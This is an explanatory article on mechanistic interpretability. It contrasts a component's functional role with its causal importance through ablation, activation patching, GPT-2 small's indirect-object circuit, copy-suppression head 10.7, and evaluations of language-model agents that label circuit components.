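# Functional role and causal importance of model components in interpretability

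## Two questions about a part of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this work exists because people design how a model learns but do not specify what it learns. To find out how a model completes a sentence, researchers have to look inside it for the parts that do so.

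Researchers can ask two questions about a part of a neural network. The first is what it computes, which includes what information it takes in, what it puts out, and what that output contributes to the larger computation. This is the part's functional role. The second is how much a stated behaviour of the model changes when a researcher intervenes on the part, which is its causal importance. Researchers often use one experiment to answer both. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) present activation patching, a standard technique, as a way to find the components responsible for particular functions, and they also treat the size of its result as a measure of importance. The two answers often agree, but they can differ in either direction, which matters to anyone who wants to change or monitor a model.

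"Component" here means any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately. Which parts qualify depends on how the model works.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear transformation to it and writes by adding its result back in.

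Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step (layer normalisation) for simplicity:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs together. A head moves information from one token position to another. Its query and key weights determine how it divides its attention among the current and earlier positions, in shares that sum to 1. Its value and output weights determine what it copies from those positions and in which direction it writes the copy into the residual stream. The two pairs of weights are separate, so one can study either on its own.

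The MLP consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines which patterns in the stream activate it, and another that determines what it adds to the stream when active. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's activations into learned features that more often have one meaning each. Heads, neurons, learned features and directions in the stream all count as components.

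After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Much of the work below measures the logit difference, which is the score, or logit, for the correct next token minus the score for a competing one. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Because the stream is a sum, the logit difference is very nearly a sum too. If a head writes a vector that raises "Mary" by 2 and "John" by 0.5, it directly contributes 1.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability for that reason. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability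 by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already added. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both names equally, such as those that only establish that a name comes next. However, it can increase by the same amount whether an intervention lowers the wrong answer's logit or raises the right one's, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

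### Ablation

The obvious way to test whether a behaviour depends on a component is to remove the component. In a transformer, this means replacing its output with an uninformative value, because later components still read from the residual stream. Researchers use three main kinds of replacement, which can produce different results.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is easy to do, but zero has no special status inside a model. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 9 and 11. The information is in the variation, and a later component may depend on the average value of about 10. Zero ablation removes both. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) raised this problem and found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models,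 also describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, which means it can put the model in a state that ordinary inputs do not produce.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so the result depends on the choice of set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that named three different people. If they had averaged over their task sentences, in which one name always occurs twice, the ablated components would still have carried the information that a name was repeated.

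Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one from a run on another input, and the researcher repeats this over many inputs and averages the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this averaging of effects from mean ablation, which inserts the average activation. The two methods can give different results, for example if a component writes 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half, and a later neuron becomes active only above 3. Mean ablation always supplies 2, a value the component never produces by itself, so the neuron never becomes active. Resample ablation supplies 4 half the time, so the neuron is active on half the runs.

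### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything a component carries. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the component's activation with the one from a second prompt that differs in one chosen respect. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from one city towards the other, that component is involved in processing the landmark or the fact that the model retrieves about it.

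Changing the second prompt changes what the procedure tests. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, "Il Colosseo è dentro". The two prompts then name the same landmark in different languages, so the procedure finds where the model represents the language of the prompt. A patching score therefore applies only to a particular contrast between prompts, and a component can score high on one contrast and zero on another.

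Patching also has a direction. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered one "corrupted":

- In denoising, the researcher puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour comes back.
- In noising, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks.

Zhang and Nanda use denoising and scale the result so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching a head into the corrupted run raises the difference to 0, the patch has recovered half of the gap and the head scores 0.5.

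Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either word's embedding, the head or the neuron makes the completion fail, so noising identifies all four. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean output already contains the results of everything before it, whereas restoring the head's output does not help while "Peace" is still corrupted.

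The situation reverses when two components work in parallel and either is enough. Noising one changes nothing, because the other is still clean, but denoising detects both. A researcher who used only one direction could therefore miss half of a mechanism without any sign of it in the data. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) have since proved that noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities. They describe noising as the current default for measuring importance.

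### The indirect object identification circuit

Researchers have tested most of these methods on the same small mechanism. In 2022 Wang and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). The correct answer is the indirect object, here "Mary", and the wrong answer is the subject, "John", which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 of these sentences, and at that value the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because its scoring is stricter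 than comparing two names.

GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues say its IOI circuit remains the most common benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms. For example, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use part of the circuit as the known correct answer when testing a new search method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small solves the task much as a person could, by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and they assign 26 of these 144 heads to the circuit, in seven groups. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

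| Group | Heads | Where they look | What Wang and colleagues take them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (3) | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token heads (2) | 2.2, 4.11 | From each token to the one before it | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads (4) | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Signal the repetition by a second route, using the previous-token heads' output |
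| S-inhibition heads (4) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the end of the sentence to the second "John" | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads (3) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the end of the sentence to the names, mostly "Mary" | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | 10.7, 11.10 | As the name movers | Write against the name they attend to, perhaps to hedge the prediction |
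| Backup name mover heads (8) | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varied | Take over the name movers' job if those are knocked out |

In the example sentence, the duplicate-token and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. There it changes what the name movers attend to, and they copy "Mary". When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLPs running, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the original logit difference.

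The labels in the last column rest on two kinds of evidence. To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a version of patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They patched the direct route from each head to the logits and held all other heads at their original values. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 this way caused a large drop in the logit difference, which showed that the three heads matter but not what they do. To learn what they do, the researchers tested the heads' weights. They passed a name's vector through a head's value and output matrices and checked whether the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head. This second test involved no ablation, and its result doesn't depend on whether the model needs these heads.

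There is less evidence for the roles of other groups of heads. Wang and colleagues list checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that they didn't have time to run. They also note that the induction heads seem to behave differently here than in earlier work, where such heads continue a repeated pattern. It seems fair to treat "name mover" as a well-tested description and some of the other names as good hypotheses.

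The evidence for importance also depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda searched for the circuit again by patching one head at a time. They corrupted the prompts in two ways, by swapping the repeated name for the other name and by adding random noise to the repeated name's vector. The two corruptions led to different sets of heads. When they scored heads by logit difference, they found only one of the three name movers with each corruption.

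### Where the two answers separate

In the IOI circuit it takes some work to say what a head does and how much it matters. A network of three units makes the distinction easier to see. The input x is either 0 or 1. Unit A outputs x. Unit B also outputs x. Unit C outputs 1 whatever the input. The network's output is

C × min(1, A + B).

The network reproduces its input. When x is 1, A + B is 2, and the minimum caps the output at 1. When x is 0, the output is 0.

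Now remove A by setting it to zero. With x at 1, B still supplies a 1, and the output stays at 1. With x at 0, nothing changes either. By this test A has no importance whatever, although there is no doubt about what it does: it detects x and passes it on. Removing C instead makes the output 0 for every input, so the behaviour is gone. Yet C carries no information about x. A researcher who hunted for this network's x-detector by zeroing units one at a time would pass over both detectors and come back with C. (Mean ablation would have cleared C of suspicion, since the average of a constant is the same constant.)

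Real models contain components like both units. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) warns against inferring that a component is necessary from its presence, its varying activation or its concentrated attention, and cites earlier ablations in which many attention heads could be removed with little loss. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, by contrast, is somewhat like C. When Wang and colleagues knocked it out, the model preferred the wrong name. But Zhang and Nanda excluded the first MLP layer from their study of a larger GPT-2 model because it strongly affects the output whatever the task. A large effect on IOI is therefore poor evidence that the layer does anything specific to indirect objects.

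*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defends ablation by arguing that if removing a head degrades performance, the head must have been contributing causally. This inference is correct, including for C, but it doesn't establish what the component contributes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "causal relevance", which an ablation or a patch can establish, from "causal role", the operation the component performs. The paper makes this distinction one of five principles for the field, because the same intervention effect may fit different accounts of the role. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they permanently destroy the region, the singing suffers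 for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues interpret the immediate breakdown as a result of sudden silencing disturbing downstream circuits, so it does not isolate what the region itself does.

They recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and then deriving predictions that a rival account would not share: where and when an intervention should have an effect, which downstream quantities should change, and which should not. In the toy network, if A passes on x, then zeroing A should lower the sum A + B from 2 to 1 when x is 1 and leave the sum unchanged when x is 0. If A were a constant like C, zeroing it would lower the sum in both cases. Only the trial with x at 0 tells the two accounts apart, because with x at 1 the sum falls from 2 to 1 and the final output stays at 1 on either account.

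Hu and colleagues' "relevance" and "role" correspond closely to causal importance and functional role, except that importance comes in degrees, while they mostly treat relevance as yes or no. They set no fixed order for their questions. This seems right, because a researcher who screened units by their effect on the output, and asked about roles only for those that passed, would never ask about A's role.

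## What it means for a component to have a function

Head 10.7, which later papers write as L10H7, is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It lowers the score of the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues (2022) thought this might be hedging, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text and concluded that it lowers the score of whatever earlier word the model is about to repeat, whether or not that word is a name.

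Both labels are claims about functional role. Whether they conflict depends on what such a claim means, and it can mean at least four things. Two of these meanings come from philosophers, who have argued since the 1970s about what it means to say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. The other two come from interpretability research.

### What the component does by itself

The simplest definition takes "function" in the mathematical sense. A component's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, whether or not the rest of the network uses those outputs. The evidence for this mapping is the component's weights and its activations on real text.

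McDougall and colleagues use the phrase "All's fair in love and" to illustrate what head 10.7 does. Earlier components predict that "love" will come next because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression.

They tested the two halves of the head's weights separately. For the output half, they calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". For the attention half, they gave the head a query containing only the vector for one predicted token and calculated which earlier token would receive the most attention. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

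The second result could have a trivial explanation. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might simply match similar vectors. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the current token's input representation as the query, and the match was much weaker. The head responds to a token that the model is predicting, which is more specific than responding to a repeated token.

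Tests on weights cover the whole vocabulary but use artificial inputs. On real text, when the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The evidence for the account of the head's attention was weaker. When the researchers kept only the part of a real query that pointed towards the predicted token, the head's attention often dropped, so it also depends on other information in the query, which they haven't identified.

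Under this definition, the two labels hardly conflict, because "negative name mover" describes the head's mapping over names, which is part of the mapping over nearly all tokens that "copy suppressor" describes. Wang and colleagues had run a similar weights test using only names, and the head wrote against the name it received in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

The definition is too easy to satisfy. Every component has a mapping, including one whose output nothing else uses. A head also does something on every input, and the mapping alone gives no reason to call some of this behavior its function and the rest incidental.

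### What the component contributes to a capacity

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the system that contains it. One picks a capacity and explains it by breaking it down into simpler things that the parts do. A part's function is its role in that explanation. For example, the heart functions as a pump when the capacity is circulating blood, but the sound it makes also has a function when the capacity is letting a doctor diagnose illness with a stethoscope.

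This makes every claim about a component's role relative to a stated capacity, which is useful for head 10.7. The head detracts from the model's capacity to name the right person in IOI sentences, so Wang and colleagues had to introduce a second capacity, avoiding high-loss mistakes, to suggest what the head was good for. The head also helps, on average, with predicting web text.

This requires stronger evidence, because a researcher must show both that the capacity changes and that the proposed role explains the change. McDougall and colleagues measured the head's effect on the loss, the penalty for giving the real next token a low probability. They mean-ablated the head and sampled from the 5% of predictions it affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit. In 80% of the sample, they found copy suppression, strictly defined: an earlier token was among the model's top ten predictions,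 the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens the head lowered most.

They then asked how much of the head's effect this one operation explains. Their method was to ablate everything else the head does. A head's output is a sum of contributions, one from each token it attends to. From each contribution they kept only the part that lowers the logit of that same token. They also replaced the contributions of most tokens with averages, sparing only the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They compared the result with ordinary mean ablation using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

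effect explained = 1 − D(everything but copy suppression ablated) / D(whole head ablated)

If ablating the whole head moves the predictions by 0.100 on average and the selective ablation moves them by 0.023, copy suppression explains 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9%, which covers only what the head writes directly to the output, the source of most of its effect on the loss. Restricting only the output half gave 81.1% and restricting only the attention half gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained effect is in what the head writes.

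Head 10.7's score of 76.9% was the highest, but the same procedure recovered more than 50% for many other heads in the late layers, so the natural comparison is with about 50% rather than zero. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute changes across individual predictions. These figures differ because the head raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, and the two cancel in the average. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone, which recovered 25% of the effect. This rose to 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. They conclude from this test that the head has other important functions. The evidence seems to support copy suppression as the head's main role, but not as its complete role.

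### What training selected the component for

The philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan tied function to history. On their view, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part exists. Hearts exist because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, so pumping blood is their function. The thumping noise hearts make did not help those animals survive, so it is a side effect, even if doctors find it useful.

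Training is a neural network's counterpart to natural selection, repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The analogy is loose because training doesn't select survivors from a population of rival heads, but it still makes sense to ask which of a head's effects led training to strengthen it. Studying the final model isn't enough to answer this, so the best evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

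McDougall and colleagues warn that the reason a head forms may differ from how it lowers the loss after training. They offer three theories of why head 10.7 formed: to curb overconfidence, to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, or to cancel the model's tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from using one matrix for both input and output. The third theory can't be the full explanation, because weaker copy suppression also appears in models with separate matrices. They proposed testing the second by checking whether suppression forms alongside copying.

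In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) have since traced the two processes through training, using the IOI task and Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each. Early in training, these models prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, well below chance, although its loss on ordinary text was falling throughout this period. Heads that copied the repeated name were part of the cause. Head 8.9, which suppresses that name in the finished model, gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Two GPT-2 models from separate training runs showed a related pattern. Early on, information about the repetition made their answers worse, while the heads that later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. Dahiya and Blondin do not establish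 that copying heads caused the worse answers in the GPT-2 models.

In Pythia, copying develops before suppression, which fits the theory that suppression develops to correct naive copying. This is weaker evidence about head 10.7, which may be a different kind of head. It suppresses the right answer, while the Pythia head suppresses the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Dahiya and Blondin also leave open why copying comes first. In three Pythia models, they transplanted the mature suppressor's weights into the early checkpoint, which closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the final logit difference. This shows that the learned weights are useful early on, but not why training produced them.

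A historical definition has the clear advantage of separating functions from side effects. If researchers ablate the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress, and the behaviour partly recovers. Nobody ablated name movers during training, so this recovery is probably a side effect. GPT-2's training did include dropout, which sets activations to zero at random and might have favoured such recovery, but McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

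### Which variable in an algorithm the component implements

In the last definition, a component's role is the variable it stands for in an algorithm that a person has written down beforehand. This definition is based on the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with first applying the theory to AI models.

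The test is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats as central to mechanistic interpretability. The researcher first pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network, and then takes two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set one variable to the value it has on the source input. Note the output.
2. Run the network on the base input, but give the paired component the activation it has on the source input. Note the output.
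3. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree. The second step is ordinary activation patching. The algorithm adds a prediction of the exact result, whereas a patching score shows only that something changed.

For head 10.7, the variable would be "the earlier word that the model is about to repeat". Suppose the base sentence is about Mary and John, and the source sentence is about Alice and Tom, with "Alice" as its correct answer. If the account is right, patching the head's output from the source sentence into the base sentence should make the head lower the score of "Alice" instead of "Mary".

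McDougall and colleagues note that the negative heads in this example do not lower the correct name's logit enough to change the model's top answer. If a researcher compared only top answers, an algorithm with no suppression step would therefore match the network as well as one with that step. The comparison has to use the logits, and the algorithm has to predict them. More generally, this test can detect a variable only through a quantity the variable affects, so a researcher who measures the wrong output can miss a component's role.

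Dahiya and Blondin used a related test on the Pythia heads that copy the wrong name. They first selected heads whose replacement improved the model's answer, 21 of 144 in the official 160-million-parameter model. They point out that this does not show that the heads copy anything. To test for copying, they changed the name that reached the selected heads from its first mention and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The heads' contribution shifted from the original name to the new one in all four models they tested. This second experiment established the heads' role, while the first measured their causal importance.

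### Components that resist a single label

Some components seem to have more than one role. In 42% of the cases where head 10.7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the top one. The top one was usually a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap". McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its relatives, which would still be one role under a slightly wider description. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined how models list several correct answers to one question, which requires them to recall new answers and avoid those already given. Most heads contributed moderately to both, which is harder to describe as a single role. On Cummins's definition, such a head has two functions because the explanation of the behaviour uses it twice.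 Someone who defines roles by mappings would look for one rule that covers both, and there may not be one.

A label can also be true of one kind of prompt and false of others. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a Pythia head that earlier work on the IOI task had labelled a previous-token head. In 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. By contrast, researchers gave head 10.7 in GPT-2 small several narrow labels that turned out to share one explanation. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it suppresses the continuation that an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, would predict, and does so more strongly than any other head in the model. Copy suppression explains both this and its behaviour on names. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* likewise examines heads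 that favour a known fact over a false statement in the prompt, and attributes their effect to general copy suppression rather than a selective response to falsehoods. It is safest to state the range of text along with the label. "Writes against the correct name on IOI sentences" remains true of head 10.7, but it doesn't describe what the head does on other text.

Several components may also share one role. Head 11.10 performs copy suppression too, and three heads are name movers. Haklay and colleagues propose testing for shared roles by exchanging the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the exchange should make little difference. On the IOI circuit, the published groups of heads were more coherent than random groups (0.21 against −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1). But exchanging two heads with little influence on the output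 could also make little difference, whatever their roles, so the test partly measures importance.

In the more difficult version, no single neuron carries the variable. Suppose two neurons have the values a = u + v and b = u − v, where u is the variable of interest. With u = 3 and v = 1 on the base input, the neurons are at 4 and 2. With u = 5 and v = 2 on the source input, they are at 7 and 3. Patching only the first neuron gives 7 and 2, which corresponds to u = 4.5 and v = 2.5, values that neither input produced. *Causal Abstraction* solves this with a distributed interchange intervention, in which the researcher converts the activations into u and v, swaps only u, and converts back, which gives 6 and 4. The component that has the role is then a direction in activation space rather than either neuron.

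### Rival descriptions of the same data

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence usually narrows the possible explanations to a set rather than to one. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. An observer cannot tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but can do so by using a magnet.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show how large the set can be even for a trivial task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy was almost no help in telling which algorithm a network used. Comparing the networks' internal representations helped more. On a measure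 where 1 means that two algorithms' networks are indistinguishable, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The method can test whether two networks share an algorithm, but it can't identify the algorithm. On IOI, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This is another reason to be careful about applying the Pythia results to head 10.7.

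Sun and Toneva add that a match with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient, since the network may match several. Hu and colleagues likewise point out that learned features are not the only way to break down a model's activity.

Head 10.7 could also reasonably be called a calibration head, since McDougall and colleagues found that removing its direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports that a copy-suppressing head in a much simpler model slightly raised the model's confidence, which suggests that a head can suppress copies without reducing confidence. The two descriptions of head 10.7, copy suppression and calibration, are compatible if one describes its mapping and the other its contribution to the whole model. They conflict as explanations of why training produced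 the head, a question on which there is little evidence.

### Role labels from language-model agents

Assigning roles by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models that can run experiments. Haklay and colleagues built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuit analyses. Its labels often agreed with the human ones, but a version that was given a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well. Claude could also list the heads of the IOI circuit from memory, along with a couple of extra heads. To test whether Claude was using the evidence, the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply only once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so memory may have helped but does not explain the performance on its own.

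Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem by using 84 small circuits whose 163 components had known roles by construction. An agent had to give each component one of five tags, such as "aggregator", describe its specific job, and identify the whole circuit's task. They also tested three of the four models on ten components of Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, that are involved in adding three numbers.

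| Model | Correct tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Llama components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The tag scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because 72 of the 163 components share one tag and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The description scores better measure whether an agent has found a component's role, and they are much lower. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations but then failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Gemini did poorly on Llama mostly because it mistook correlation between a component's output and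 the answer for causation.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the overall task as often as the structured agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. A correct description of what a circuit achieves is therefore poor evidence that an agent has worked out what the parts do. The agents used models from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

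## What it means for behaviour to depend on a component

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues denoised head 9.9, one of the three name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the logit difference rose by 2.575 on average, more than for any other head in the model. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, and eleven other heads scored higher on this test.

Both figures are correct. Causal importance is a family of quantities, and each member depends on a choice of behaviour, metric, inputs and replacement value:

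importance = average over the inputs of (metric with the component intact − metric with it replaced)

### Choices behind an importance score

A poor metric can completely hide an ablation's effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on simple additions, where it got 0.0% right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The model got 99.5% right on a copying task, in which the prompt gave four words and repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. An ablation could make the right answer much less probable but still the model's top answer, leaving accuracy unchanged. Huang ranked heads by their effect on the log-probability of the right answer, because it can change in both cases.

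The metric also depends on the researcher's goal. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates two goals that earlier work often mixed: finding the components that help with a task, and explaining everything the model does on it. On IOI, head 10.7 lowers the correct name's score, so it belongs only in a circuit built for the second goal. The benchmark therefore scores circuits both by how well they perform the task and by how closely they match the full model.

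Changing the second prompt also changes what the experiment tests, as in the two versions of the Colosseum experiment. Mueller and colleagues say that this prompt largely defines the task.

A component may also matter to the stated behaviour only because it matters to the model's behaviour in general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. With one search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, with a gap of 27 to 29 points.

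Huang's copying experiment had a similar problem. Zeroing one of the five top heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, far more than zeroing a random head. But the heads' extra effect on copying over arithmetic was not clearly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun weakened the evidence (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers. None of the five is among the IOI circuit's four induction heads, although the task is to continue a repeated pattern.

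Even "zero out this head" is ambiguous in code. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. A program that Huang audited zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, which removes part of every head's output. Its scores correlated at 0.057 with those from zeroing the slice before the multiplication, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

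### Necessity, sufficiency and kinds of effect

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when a researcher replaces the component's activation and changes nothing else directly. It is sufficient if its normal activation produces the behaviour in a run that otherwise lacks it. Real effects are seldom all or nothing, so researchers grade them. Li and Subramani define the necessity of a circuit as

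necessity = (accuracy with a random control set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / normal accuracy

Suppose a model normally scores 90%, but scores 20% without the circuit and 80% without a control set of the same size and mix of component types. Comparing the circuit with the control set corrects for the damage that removing any such set would do. The circuit's necessity is then 0.67.

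Whether a component is sufficient depends on the state of the others. Suppose a toy network outputs C × min(1, A + B), where A and B both copy the input x and C is always 1. If a researcher runs it on x = 0 but gives A its value from x = 1, the output is 1, because C is still 1. If they instead run it on x = 1 and zero everything except A, the output is 0, because C is now 0. Researchers use both tests, but A is sufficient only by the first.

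A component's total effect includes how later components respond when it is changed. Its direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through them, and its indirect effect is the rest. If a name mover head raises the logit difference by 2 directly, and a later copy-suppressing head lowers it by 0.5 in response, the name mover's direct effect is 2, its indirect effect is −0.5 and its total effect is 1.5. Ordinary ablation and patching measure total effects, while path patching can isolate direct ones.

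The same words have different meanings in causal mediation analysis, the statistical theory behind activation patching. There, the cause is the change of prompt. The total effect is the whole difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the chosen component, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses it, including what all the other heads contribute. The following derivation uses the terms from mediation analysis.

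### Why noising and denoising disagree

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the component. Y(a) is the metric on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the same metric when M's activation is replaced with the one from the corrupted prompt. There are four possible runs. The last column gives the toy network's output when x = 1 is the clean input, x = 0 is the corrupted input and A is the component.

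| Run | Prompt | Component's activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | Clean | Corrupted | 1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | Corrupted | Clean | 1 |
| Y(a′) | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |

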